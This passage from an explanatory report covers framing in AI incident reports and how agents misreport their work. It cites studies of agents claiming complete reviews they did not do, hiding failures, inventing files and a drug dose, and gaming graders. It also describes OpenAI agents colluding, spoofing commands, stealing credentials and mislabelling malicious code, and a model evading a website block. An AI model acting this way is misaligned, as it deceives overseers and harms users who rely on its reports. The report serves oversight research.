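Calling a report slanted seems to require a neutral version to compare it with, and there may not be one. Flusberg and colleagues argue that framing is unavoidable, because an author has to choose some words and some order. They also think readers are often right to respond to it. For example, an engineer who writes "2 of 14 tests failed" probably expected all 14 to pass, and a reader can learn that from the wording. Even people who study the problem disagree about which framing is acceptable. In the story experiment, three of the authors relabeled 18 cases in which their model judges had disagreed about whether a change was justified, and all three agreed on only two.

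Background knowledge helps reviewers resist framing. Flusberg and colleagues describe a study in which people who knew little about basketball thought more highly of a player who "made 60%" of free throws than of one who "missed 40%". Fans, who knew that both figures were poor, showed no such difference. Similarly, telling a reviewer how many of the 14 tests passed before the deletion would help more than any choice between "passed" and "failed". Three checks can also help a reviewer find out how much a report's wording matters, without first agreeing on a neutral version.

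### Comparing the report with a template

An organization can agree in advance on how reports should describe events, then check each report for departures from those rules. Four of the conditions Park and colleagues used to define distortion would be a good starting point.

| Condition | Meets it | Breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| A harmful act keeps its actor. | "The agent deleted 4,120 production rows." | "A cleanup removed 4,120 production rows." |
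| Those who caused harm and those who suffered it keep their roles. | "The agent's deletion left 22 customers without accounts." | "A misplaced password caught the agent out." |
| Causes stay linked to their effects. | "The agent's deletion removed 312 customer accounts." | "The agent deleted some rows. The alert concerned 312 missing accounts." |
| Disputed claims keep their source. | "The agent said it needed another password." | "The agent needed another password." |

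The template could also require chronological order and a denominator from the log for every percentage. Comparing a report with the agreed wording shows exactly where the report departs from it, but not whether the agreed wording is neutral or whether a departure would change anyone's mind. Some departures are sensible, such as starting a customer notice with whether accounts are working again.

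### Rewording the report

A rewording test measures whether the framing changes a reader's verdict. The tester writes several versions of a report with the same facts but a different slant, and several plain paraphrases that keep the original slant. Separate raters, who may be people or models, score the severity of the incident from one version each. Then:

framing effect = average score for the reslanted versions − average score for the plain paraphrases

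Suppose the plain paraphrases of a mild report average 2.6 out of 5, and the versions that follow the template average 3.4. The framing effect is then 0.8 points, which could easily affect whether anyone investigates further.

Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, ran a similar test on four Chinese models, using headlines about 30 real and 30 invented events. On a five-point scale, emotional headlines raised the severity rating by 0.65 to 0.88 points and positive ones lowered it by 0.34 to 0.52. The emotional headlines also replaced exact numbers with approximate ones, so wording alone may not explain all of the increase. When the models also had the article, the bias fell by 54% to 80%. A system that triages incidents should therefore receive the relevant log entries, not just the report's title or summary.

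The plain paraphrases are needed as a comparison because any change in wording can change a model's answers. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, gave three small models decisions such as which patient to treat first. Rewriting the scenario to stress particular values changed 36% to 47% of the decisions, while ordinary paraphrasing changed 18% to 22%. More vivid wording changed 9% to 17%, no more than paraphrasing did. Without the comparison, those changes would have looked like a framing effect.

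The instructions to the rater have to stay the same too. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), a judge model rated more responses as harmful when its instructions called it a "seasoned content safety specialist" than when they called it a "senior AI safety evaluator". *JudgeSense* (2026) notes that it is hard to separate the effect of wording from random variation in a judge's ratings, since a model can give different answers to identical text. Repeating each rating several times makes the two easier to separate.

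Results from one rater may not apply to another. *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026) compared neutral and moralized wordings of the same information about patients competing for treatment. With the moralized wording, GPT-5-mini changed its decision nearly every time. GPT-5.2 changed its decision about twice as often with the moralized wording as with the neutral one when the information concerned wealth, but hardly more often when it concerned caring for others.

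A score may also stay the same because the rater doesn't respond to changes in the report. In *Audit Without Verification* (2026), models had to decide which agent in a chain had introduced a fault. GPT-4.1 Mini blamed the first agent in 95% of the cases where a document was missing, whichever document it was. A rater like that would make any report look free of framing effects.

A change in the score shows that the verdict depends on the wording, but not which wording is fairer. A gap of 0.8 points could mean that the original was too mild or that the new version was too harsh. The test also can't detect a fact that every version leaves out.

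### Writing from opposite briefs

Asking a model for a neutral version would be simpler, but the result may not be neutral. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) found that models overestimate how well their own rewrites of partisan news work, and that softening the language isn't enough without changing the underlying framing. In the story experiment, the "neutral observer" was the most lenient of the twelve narrators, reducing the perpetrator's responsibility in 35 of 42 distortions, compared with 30 of 79 for a bereaved relative.

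An alternative is to ask for two slanted reports. One model writes the most favorable account of the agent that the log supports, another writes the least favorable, and both cite log lines. For the ten-line log, the favorable account might read:

"After the staging login failed, the agent used a password from a configuration file. It deleted 4,120 rows, restored 290 of the 312 customer accounts among them, and ran 14 tests, of which 12 passed."

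The unfavorable one might read:

"The operator had told the agent to leave production alone. The agent found a password, wrote that it was probably for production, deleted 4,120 production rows, and closed the alert while 22 customers still had no accounts."

Both accounts include the password and the 4,120 rows, so a fair report should too. Only the unfavorable one mentions the instruction, the warning and the closed alert, and only the favorable one mentions the failed login and the tests. A reviewer can check which of the details that differ appear in the actual report. If it matches the favorable account on nearly all of them, it probably needs rewriting.

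The two accounts show how far apart accurate descriptions of the same log can be. The truth may be much closer to one account than the other, because in some incidents the agent really was reckless and in others it did nothing wrong. One model may also argue more persuasively than the other, making a weak case look stronger. Repeating the exercise with the models' briefs swapped would help reveal this. Two copies of the same model may overlook the same log entry, so both should start from a list of material entries that someone else has drawn up.

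## When an agent reports on its own work

Many operators would read no account of the deletion except the final message, in line 10 of the ten-line log. An agent has an advantage over other authors because the results of its actions are usually still in its context, the text a model can draw on as it writes. But it is also describing its own work, which somebody will judge.

### Telling error from deception

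An overclaim is a report by an agent of work that its transcript shows it did not do. "The agent restored every affected account" is an overclaim, because line 7 records 290 of 312. An undisclosed gap is unfinished work that the report doesn't mention. For example, the agent might report the 290 restored accounts but leave out the other 22. A checker can establish an overclaim just by comparing the message with the log. The same comparison can reveal a gap, but somebody has to decide whether the reader needed to know about it.

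A transcript seldom shows whether a false or incomplete report was an honest error or deliberate deception. It can show that the agent received the result in line 7 before it wrote the message, but not whether the model noticed the 22 missing accounts. Visible reasoning occasionally helps. If the agent had written "I'll say they're all back so nobody asks", most reviewers would call the message a lie. But innocent-looking reasoning doesn't rule out deception, because a model's visible reasoning doesn't always match the process behind its actions.

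Researchers disagree about what to call this behavior. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, call it "upward deception", a term borrowed from research on employees who hide failures from their managers. They apply it whenever the final report suggests success and the transcript shows failure. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, call the same behavior "completion unfaithfulness" because a transcript alone can't reveal intent. Their term is safer, since neither definition requires evidence of what the model meant to do.

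### OverclaimBench

Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench to measure overclaiming on long but feasible tasks. The agents had to audit the security of a billing service (100 files), review the settings of a cloud system (100), decide whether a payments service was ready for release (221), check a collection of mathematical proofs (240) and plan a software team's next round of work (519). Every set of files fit within the context window of each commercial model tested. The instructions asked the agents to report how they had scoped the review and did not encourage lying.

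Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code, which left 1,140 runs. A file counted as read if the agent read even one line of it, but the agents still left at least one file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those 774 runs, the agent wrote a misleading report, either claiming a complete review or not disclosing the gap.

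| Model | Runs with an unread file | Of those: claimed a complete review | Left the gap undisclosed | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78% | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82% | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
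| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60% | 58% | 8% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 74% | 9% | 18% |
| All models | 68% | 53% | 28% | 20% |

Some of the false claims were extreme. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proofs but reported reading all of them in full. Claude Opus 5 opened 175 of the 221 files in the payments service but wrote that it had read all 221, "not a sample". Other reports were misleading without stating anything false. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". This was true, but it had never opened 85 of them. Some reports did disclose what the agent hadn't read. In another run, Opus 5 named the 113 proofs it hadn't read in one folder as the main gap in its findings.

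The researchers had also planted one to four defects in each set of files, such as a fraud alarm whose response was switched off. They counted how many each report missed.

| Type of run | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| The agent read something from every file | 32% |
| The agent left the gap undisclosed | 42% |
| The agent falsely claimed a complete review | 58% |
| The agent admitted the gap | 77% |

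Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file. The misses came mostly from not reading the relevant lines, not from the false claim itself. Agents reported a defect 83% of the time when all the evidence for it had reached them and 2% of the time when it hadn't. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed the most defects, but their readers knew about the gap and could ask for more work.

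In a separate experiment, Smyth and colleagues either required six of the models to hand parts of the work to subagents (other agents that the main one directs) or forbade them to. Requiring subagents cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600. With fewer incomplete reviews, misleading reports fell from 46% to about 31% of all runs. But the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 81% to 94%, so anyone who received an incomplete review was even less likely to learn that it was incomplete.

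These rates come from only five tasks and don't describe agents' work in general. The researchers designed the tasks to demand thorough reading, partly because simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce the behavior. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between models. The judge model that classified the reports gave the same verdict all eight times on 91% of the incomplete runs, so it was consistent, but its verdicts could still be wrong.

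### What agents mention in real sessions

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured how much of an agent's work its self-report mentions, using the 5,851 real coding sessions described earlier. They call an agent's plan and self-report its "narrative layer", because the agent writes both. Their measure of missing actions is:

omission = 1 − (logged actions that a claim refers to ÷ all logged actions)

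In the ten-line log, the agent takes six actions before its final message (lines 2, 3, 5, 7, 8 and 9). The shortened message about the access problem, the password, the removed records, the 290 accounts and the tests refers to five of them, so its omission score is 1/6, or 17%. The missing action is closing the alert, which a reviewer would want to know about, so a message with a low omission score can still leave out something serious.

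In the real sessions, self-reports omitted an average of 90.6% of logged actions. The method almost guarantees a high figure because it can match each claim to only one action. In a session with the median four claims and 59 actions, a report could be credited with mentioning at most 7% of the actions, and "reformatted 30 files" would count as mentioning one edit. The figure therefore reflects how heavily agents condense their work and doesn't measure how much they conceal.

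To test what a reader could reconstruct, the researchers gave a model only the self-report and asked it to list the types of action the report implied, such as reading, writing or running commands. The list matched the log poorly, with an average F1 score of 0.20. Omission was also a weak warning sign, as it was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where a developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

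The study also tested whether reports drift toward the agent's original plan. It reduced the plan, log and report to sequences of action types and compared them using the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of steps that appears in both sequences in the same order, with gaps allowed:

divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log) ÷ steps in the plan

repair = [LCS(report, plan) − LCS(report, log)] ÷ steps in the report

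Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It does everything except the edit, then reports that it did all three steps. The log contains two of the three planned steps, so divergence is 1/3. The report matches all three steps in the plan but only two in the log, so repair is also 1/3. A positive repair score means the report resembles the plan more than it resembles what happened.

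Across the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median repair score was zero, so reports weren't generally closer to the plan than to the log. But the score rose by about 0.08 for every 0.1 increase in divergence. When agents had departed furthest from their plans, their reports usually resembled the plan more than the log.

Part of that trend is built into the formulas. When divergence is zero, the log contains the whole plan in order, so anything the report shares with the plan it also shares with the log, and repair can't be positive. As divergence grows, higher scores become possible. The researchers adjusted for the lengths of the three sequences, but that doesn't remove the link. Comparing each plan and log with a report from a different session would show how much of the trend is arithmetic. The drift is still plausible, because an agent that no longer has clear access to every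 step might fall back on its plan when it writes. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich don't interpret the drift as a sign of intent.

### Reports that developers objected to

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used GPT-5.4 to search 20,574 real sessions for episodes in which developers told an agent that it had got something wrong. They found 16,118. Two experts checked a sample of 200 and judged 93% to be genuine. Inaccurate self-reporting appeared in 22.58% of the episodes, and only breaking a developer's rules and misunderstanding the request were more common. Typically, an agent reported that a test, upload or deployment had succeeded and the developer replied that it hadn't.

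The 22.58% figure is a share of complaints, not the share of self-reports that were wrong. It leaves out every false report the developer believed, so this method is less likely to find the more convincing ones.

Problems of all kinds became less frequent per message between February 2025 and April 2026, but inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of them. This trend is hard to interpret because command-line agents also became more common in the data, and their episodes involved inaccurate self-reporting more often (27%) than those of agents inside code editors (20%). The share also rose within each group, but not by a statistically significant amount.

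### Tasks made impossible

Guo and colleagues tested what agents report when they can't succeed. They gave 11 models 200 tasks, each with an added obstacle. A judge model, GPT-5, then checked whether the final answer disclosed the problem.

| Obstacle | Undisclosed behavior | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading the file is broken. | The agent answers without reporting the failure. | 63% |
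| The file lacks the necessary information. | The agent answers anyway. | 76% |
| The file is unreadable, but a similar one is nearby. | The agent uses the other file without saying so. | 54% |
| There is no download tool. | The agent doesn't report that the download failed. | 72% |
| The file to download doesn't exist. | The agent doesn't report that the download failed. | 61% |

When the file didn't exist, agents also invented one and saved it under the requested name in 45% of cases. An invented file didn't count against an agent that labeled it as a placeholder. In one transcript, an agent searched for the dose of a blood thinner, recorded that it had found none, and then gave a specific dose with a plausible explanation. This is stronger evidence that an agent knowingly misstated the facts than an unread file is, because the agent had just recorded that its search failed.

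The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to current ones. The findings about instructions are probably more useful. When Guo and colleagues repeated some tasks with three of the models without requiring a fixed answer format, such as multiple choice, undisclosed failures fell by 23 to 40 percentage points. An incident form with required fields could create the same pressure, so every field should let the author write "unknown" or "could not check".

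Telling the agents not to guess and to report anything unusual cut the rate by 33 to 48 percentage points. But the three models still failed to disclose the problem in 25% to 50% of cases.

### Better results in the laboratories' own tests

AI developers also test how honestly their models describe their own work, and some of their results are much better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a test that starts from a coding session where something went wrong, such as a failing test, a missing feature or a design decision that nobody approved. The user then asks the model to summarize the work, sometimes adding that it looks like a great job. Opus 4.8 left out the important problems in 3.7% of cases, compared with 27.6% for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model.

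Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports the same kind of test on Mythos 5. The text gives no exact rate but reports that Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Opus 4.8 and clearly better than all the other Claude models tested, some of which gave dishonest summaries more than half the time. The coding sessions were hard cases because Anthropic selected ones in which the original model had misled the user.

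Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. On OverclaimBench, 75% of Fable 5's incomplete reviews were misleading. The two results are compatible because the tests differ in several ways.

| | Anthropic's summary test | OverclaimBench |
|---|---|---|
| Whose work the model describes | Another model's, presented as its own | Its own |
| What went wrong | Something visible in the session, such as a failing test | The agent never opened some of the files |
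| Length | Short compared with real sessions | 100 to 519 files |
| What the rate measures | Flawed sessions whose problems the summary leaves out | Incomplete reviews whose gap the report hides or denies |

The second row probably matters most. A model can report a failing test by repeating the error message in the transcript, but an unopened file produces no message, so the model has to compare the files it was given with those it opened. A model could have become much better at reporting errors without becoming any better at keeping track of what it skipped. Anthropic warns that its test is shorter than the real sessions in which these failures tend to occur. Its examples of Mythos 5's shortcomings include a case in which the model said it had tested work end to end when it hadn't.

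Progress can also be uneven within one developer's tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 calls it the company's most aligned model on an automated audit of behavior, but also reports a "surprising number" of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Opus 5 also makes up facts slightly more often than Opus 4.8, despite being more accurate overall. In another test, Anthropic gave its models flawed data or flawed analysis code. Mythos 5 noticed every problem, as Opus 4.8 had, but was less explicit about the flaws and more likely to present them as deliberate design choices. In one case, the code counted missing ages as zero. Opus 4.8 fixed this and told the user, while Mythos 5 kept the zeros and called them a "convention", though it warned that they skewed the results. A developer that counted only the problems each model found would miss this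 difference in how frankly they were reported.

### Does training reward apparent success?

The leading explanation for overclaiming is that reinforcement learning can reward it. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the results, and an update makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Suppose two agents each read 175 of 221 files. One admits this, and the other claims to have read all 221. If the grader sees only the final report, it will probably give the second agent the higher score. Reading the remaining 46 files would also earn a high score but take more work. Repeated many times, such scoring would teach a model to claim success.

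Several findings fit this account. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI attributed earlier false claims by its o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of o3 from different stages of a training run and taught each one that its grader favored one behavior and its users or developers favored another. Later versions were more likely to choose the behavior the grader favored.

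Anthropic found similar reasoning in an early version of Opus 4.8. A user asked the model to schedule a lesson for a date that had already passed. The model speculated that "the grader's environment" might have a different clock, and did not ask what the user meant. Anthropic concluded that the model at that stage prioritized appearing to succeed over actually succeeding.

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed internal activity associated with being graded while a version of Mythos 5 worked on coding tasks. The model then declared less often that it had followed the user's instructions, drew less attention to its own good conduct, and flagged fewer minor decisions as judgment calls. Its training reward also fell. This suggests that awareness of a grader affects how the model writes about its work, but the effects were mostly stylistic, and Anthropic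 didn't measure whether false claims became less common.

Two findings also count against a simple version of the explanation. Anthropic found little sign of grader awareness when its staff used Mythos 5 for ordinary work. Opus 4.8 made fewer misleading claims than earlier models, even though it had reasoned about graders early in training.

Other causes could produce the same reports. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training tasks might have been so easy that models always did the work they reported and never had to distinguish doing it from claiming it. Guo and colleagues point out that a tool failure often appears as one short line of text, which an agent may treat as a minor glitch. An agent may also lose track of what it has read.

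Smyth and colleagues didn't test whether rewards cause overclaiming. One way to test this would be to train two copies of a model on the same long reviews. The first copy's grader would see only its reports, while the second copy's grader would also see which files it had opened. If the first copy overclaimed more on new tasks, that would be strong evidence for the reward explanation.

Given this explanation, an obvious remedy is to reward models for admitting failure. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI did this after o3 by training models on tasks they couldn't complete. The training seems to have helped only with some kinds of failure. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, GPT-5 disclosed the problem every time the file it was meant to download didn't exist, but hid the problem in 63% of cases when its file reader was broken. The later GPT-5.6 models gave misleading reports in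 94% of their incomplete runs on OverclaimBench. Neither study compared the same model with and without the training, so the training may have helped more than these figures suggest.

### Training models to confess

OpenAI has also tried rewarding honesty separately from the main task. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), its researchers had a version of GPT-5 answer a request and then write a confession, an account of whether it had followed its instructions and where it had fallen short. The grader rewarded the confession only for honesty, and the confession did not affect the score for the main answer, so a model that had cut corners to get a good score could admit it without losing that score.

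When the main answer contained a lie or left out a shortcoming, the model often admitted it in the confession, and training made the confessions modestly more honest. OpenAI reported that in tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That figure depends on how often the model misbehaved as well as how often it confessed. For example, a model that broke its instructions in 10% of cases and failed to confess in 44% of those would get the same result.

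A confession doesn't correct the original report, and it can't include mistakes the agent never noticed. An agent that wrongly believes it has read every file won't confess to skipping any. The confession is also another self-report, so a reviewer still has to check it against the log, but it can make checking much quicker by identifying the claims that most need it.

Asking a direct question can help even without special training. Anthropic gave its models problems whose answers they might find in restricted files. When asked afterward whether they had seen leaked information, the models admitted it in the vast majority of cases. But when the instructions described using leaked information as "cheating", all the models became less likely to mention it in their final explanations. So an operator would do better to ask an agent "Which files did you not open?" than "Did you cut corners?"

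### Detecting false reports from internal activity

Xu and colleagues developed MCAIR, a system that looks for signs of a false report in the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. It combines measurements from the first step of a task, the last few steps before the report, and the step that produces the report. A simple statistical classifier, called a probe, turns these measurements into a risk score between 0 and 1.

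The researchers trained the probe on runs by three small open models (Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-12B) on both possible tasks and the impossible ones from Guo and colleagues. People labeled the final reports on the failed tasks. On new tasks, the probe scored a randomly chosen false report higher than a randomly chosen faithful one about 92% of the time. The best judge model for each agent did so 83% to 84% of the time. The probe could also score a run before the agent had written its report.

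When the score passed 0.5, MCAIR prompted the agent to review its evidence and disclose any failure or substitute source. This lowered the rate of false reports under all three sets of instructions.

| Model | Instructions | Without MCAIR | With MCAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B | Don't give up | 58% | 18% |
| Gemma3-12B | Neutral | 58% | 19% |
| Gemma3-12B | Report limitations | 38% | 14% |
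| Qwen3-8B | Don't give up | 81% | 20% |
| Qwen3-8B | Neutral | 74% | 16% |
| Qwen3-8B | Report limitations | 33% | 10% |

The average reduction was 40.6 percentage points. The researchers didn't show how much of this came from the probe, because they didn't compare MCAIR with a system that asked every agent to review its evidence, whatever its score. The probe may also partly detect trouble with the task instead of dishonesty in the report. Every false report in the data came from an impossible task, while many of the faithful ones came from tasks where nothing had gone wrong. A harder and more relevant test would compare false reports only with honest admissions of failure.

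The judge models in the comparison, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, were much weaker than the best available in 2026. The method also needs access to a model's internal activity, which customers of most commercial models don't have. So for now, developers can use it more easily than the people who receive the reports.

Examining a model's internal activity might eventually help show what it intended, but current tools are not reliable enough to establish this. In one run, Mythos 5 found the finished solution to a coding task in the project's history, used it, and didn't mention it in the final report. Anthropic used a tool that translates internal activity into words, and its output described reasoning that had to look like "good engineering practice". That suggests the model was disguising what it had done. But Anthropic warns that the tool's output is sometimes fabricated, so this AI-written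 account needs checking too.

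## When one AI system writes up the misbehavior of another

If an agent's account of its own work is unreliable, someone else has to read the transcript. After a large incident, other models now do much of that reading. The best-documented example is METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research is an AI safety organization.

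In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents found a way to exchange messages during a hacking test in which the company had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to find out how OpenAI scored the test so that they could cheat on it.

### How the investigation worked

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and published their report on August 26. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board.

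Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is a piece of text averaging about three quarters of a word). Even at one million tokens each, reading them all at 250 words a minute would have taken one person more than 30 years of full-time work. Three people reading without a break for six ten-hour days would have finished fewer than four transcripts. The text was also hard to follow. For example, the first message on the board read "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". Its author wanted ideas because the program it had to attack discarded the output of the bug it had to use.

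The investigators therefore delegated most of the reading to analysis agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. They used about $400,000 worth of access, which OpenAI provided free. About 5% of the agents in the attack also ran on Sol. As far as the investigators could tell, the rest ran on an unreleased research model.

The analysis agents did many different jobs, but a search for a particular behavior usually had four steps:

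1. The investigators chose what to look for, such as attempts to deceive people. They ran twelve of these searches on the full set of transcripts.
2. Sol read every transcript in sections and listed the relevant entries, with an explanation of each and a rating of its importance from 1 to 5.
3. Another analysis agent read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the others, returned to some of the transcripts, and wrote up its conclusions and the most notable anecdotes.
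4. The investigators read the write-ups and some of the transcript passages behind them.

The investigators also read many board messages and some random transcript passages themselves. But in most cases one model had selected a passage and another had summarized it before a person saw it, and either step could lose material facts. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, and the investigators had no time to use much of what some searches produced.

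Some of the AI's work was easy to check. The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators and their analysis agents estimated them from moments when an agent saw the real time. To test the method, they hid known times one by one and compared them with the estimates. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The test favored stretches of transcript with many known times, and the worst estimate was about nine hours off. Still, it gave the investigators an idea of how far to trust the dates in their timeline, whereas they had no known answers to use in checking whether an agent had deceived anybody.

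### Errors, borrowed views and possible deception

METR lists three limitations that come from relying on AI. The first is that the analysis agents probably made errors nobody caught. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and the investigators took some time to notice. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception by the agents under investigation missed their "spoofing", in which a transcript shows one command while the computer runs another. A later search found spoofing in 96 transcripts but missed other cases, including one by the agent that had started the message board.

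The searches returned false positives too. In one search for agents that considered alerting a human, only three to six of the ten hits were genuine. The results also depended heavily on the instructions. The final search found that at least 20% of the agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier searches with looser criteria had put the share at around 50%. A reader who saw only one of those figures could not tell how much it depended on the criteria.

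Bias is another limit. The investigators found that Sol would often "uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was reading. They worry that its anecdotes made the agents look more honest, or more impressive and better coordinated, than they were. A reader could therefore underestimate how badly the agents behaved or overestimate what they could do.

Finally, the investigation had no protection against an analysis agent that deliberately misled the investigators. Sol had already cooperated with other agents in activity it knew was not allowed, and the investigators note that reading about such cooperation might have made it more likely to collude. They noticed no lies in its analysis but aren't confident they would have detected any.

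### The misleading commit message

One agent used stolen credentials to propose malicious code for a private Hugging Face project. In its commit message (the short note attached to a code change), the agent wrote "isolated diagnostics", and in the proposal it described the code as a temporary network check. METR lists the episode among its strongest examples of an agent trying to deceive humans.

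The analysis agent that wrote up the episode didn't clearly state that the behavior was malicious and deceptive. The investigators considered this omission a substantial distortion. When they had a second analysis agent review the episode, it replied that the first might have *overstated* the problem, because the agent whose behavior was in question had approval from others on the message board and, as far as it knew, might have had approval from the project's owner.

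Neither excuse is convincing. The other agents on the board had no authority over Hugging Face's code, so their approval shows only that several agents supported the attack. The owner's approval is speculation, and the stolen credentials are evidence against it. Approval also wouldn't make "isolated diagnostics" an honest description of malicious code. A faithful account would need only one sentence: "The agent used stolen credentials to propose malicious code, which it labeled 'isolated diagnostics'."

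Checking the first write-up claim by claim might have missed the problem, because the fault was something the write-up didn't state explicitly. A required yes-or-no field on whether the agent described its actions accurately to other people would probably have worked better, since a person could have compared the analysis agent's answer with the commit message.

Another agent considered loading code in a way that, as METR paraphrases its reasoning, would be "less suspicious". An analysis agent argued that this meant less suspicious to a filter that rejects malicious-looking web links, not to a person. This charitable reading may well be right, but readers can't fully check it because METR gives only a paraphrase of the agent's reasoning alongside the analysis agent's explanation.

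The investigators reported that they did not see either analysis agent plainly lie about the commit message, and had no specific evidence that either had played down the deception on purpose. But the two write-ups would have misled a reader who saw nothing else, whether or not the agents intended it.

### Was there an alternative?

The investigators argue that a similar investigation would have been "completely infeasible" without AI in the time they had, and the length of the transcripts supports this. They also concede that a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors and written more useful reports. Improving the agents' instructions during the investigation helped somewhat but didn't solve the problem.

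Having people read a small random sample and report only what they found there would have worked for common behaviors. If 7% of the transcripts contained spoofing, a random sample of 30 would have had about an 89% chance of including at least one of them. But three people couldn't have read even 30 transcripts in full, and the sample would probably have missed rare events, such as the first theft of working credentials.

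A more practical safeguard is to tell readers which findings a person has checked. METR often does this. For instance, in a table of agents' motives for joining the attack, it reports that 97 of 100 wanted access to the scoring system or information about it, but it warns that the investigators didn't inspect the classifications in detail. The figure is still useful, but readers know to treat it as a model's count.

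### Claude's review of Anthropic's assessments

AI developers also use models to examine other models before release. For its assessment of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic automatically screened a significant fraction of the transcripts from the model's reinforcement learning. Its experts read only hundreds or thousands of transcripts themselves, so they too relied on software to find most of what mattered.

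Automated monitoring of the model's use inside the company found attempts to get around a block on certain websites in less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. In one case, the model wrote that its method was "getting into evasion territory" but went ahead because it considered the task legitimate. Anthropic describes such cases as attempts to bypass the block and quotes the model's justification as the model's own words. The write-up of the commit message also needed to separate what the agent did from the excuse it gave. The measured rate depends on the accuracy of the monitoring. If the monitoring caught only half of the attempts, the true rate would be twice as high.

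Anthropic also had a model review the assessment itself. It gave the more capable Claude Mythos Preview a near-final draft of the section on Opus 4.8's alignment. The reviewer could also read many of the company's internal chat channels, including most of the staff's discussion of the assessment, and send subagents to look for specific information. Anthropic asked it whether the draft contained material misrepresentations, left out important concerns or otherwise fell short. Anthropic also requested a short opinion that it could publish without revealing competitive secrets, helping people misuse the model or making poorly supported claims.

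The published review calls the draft "broadly accurate and candid" and reports no false statements or bad-faith omissions. It makes three criticisms:

- The draft concluded that the model's speculation about graders hadn't affected its outward behavior, but no test had looked specifically for training-gaming, in which a model behaves in whatever way it expects training to reward.
- Staff had often discussed a pattern in which the model stopped work early and presented this as a matter of principle. The draft didn't clearly connect users' reports of this with evidence from the model's internal activity that it knew it was taking a shortcut.
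- The staff needed to confirm that a claim about late training also applied to the version they were about to release.

Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable and agreed that it should ideally have better measurements of training-gaming.

The instructions also told the reviewer to avoid earlier reviews. Without that instruction, it had found its review of the previous model's assessment and produced a very similar one. Using several AI reviews as a safeguard may therefore provide little more evidence than using one if the later reviewers have all read the first review.

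The system card for Claude Sonnet 5 includes a similar review, again by Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview found no material misrepresentations, but noted that the draft left out a pattern of "approval-shortcutting" and described fewer of the model's regressions than the internal list did. It also found one passage "somewhat gentler" than the internal version, but considered this within an author's normal discretion. It also suggested mentioning that most of the bad behavior had appeared only under adversarial testing, which would have made the model look better.

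Anthropic published a version of this review that the reviewer had revised after a brief conversation with a person. The original also objected that the draft left out two regressions in how the model responds to suicidal users and said too little about leaks of confidential information. The person explained what the section was meant to cover, and Anthropic considers responses to suicidal users outside its scope. The reviewer investigated the leaks further and decided they had not become more common. These may be good reasons for the revision, which Anthropic disclosed in a caption. But a company that can discuss a review with the reviewer before publication has some influence over it, so it would be better to publish both versions.

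These reviews test whether a draft matches the staff's internal discussions. They can expose a company that plays down what its employees know, but they're much less likely to reveal misbehavior the employees never noticed.

### How well models classify incidents

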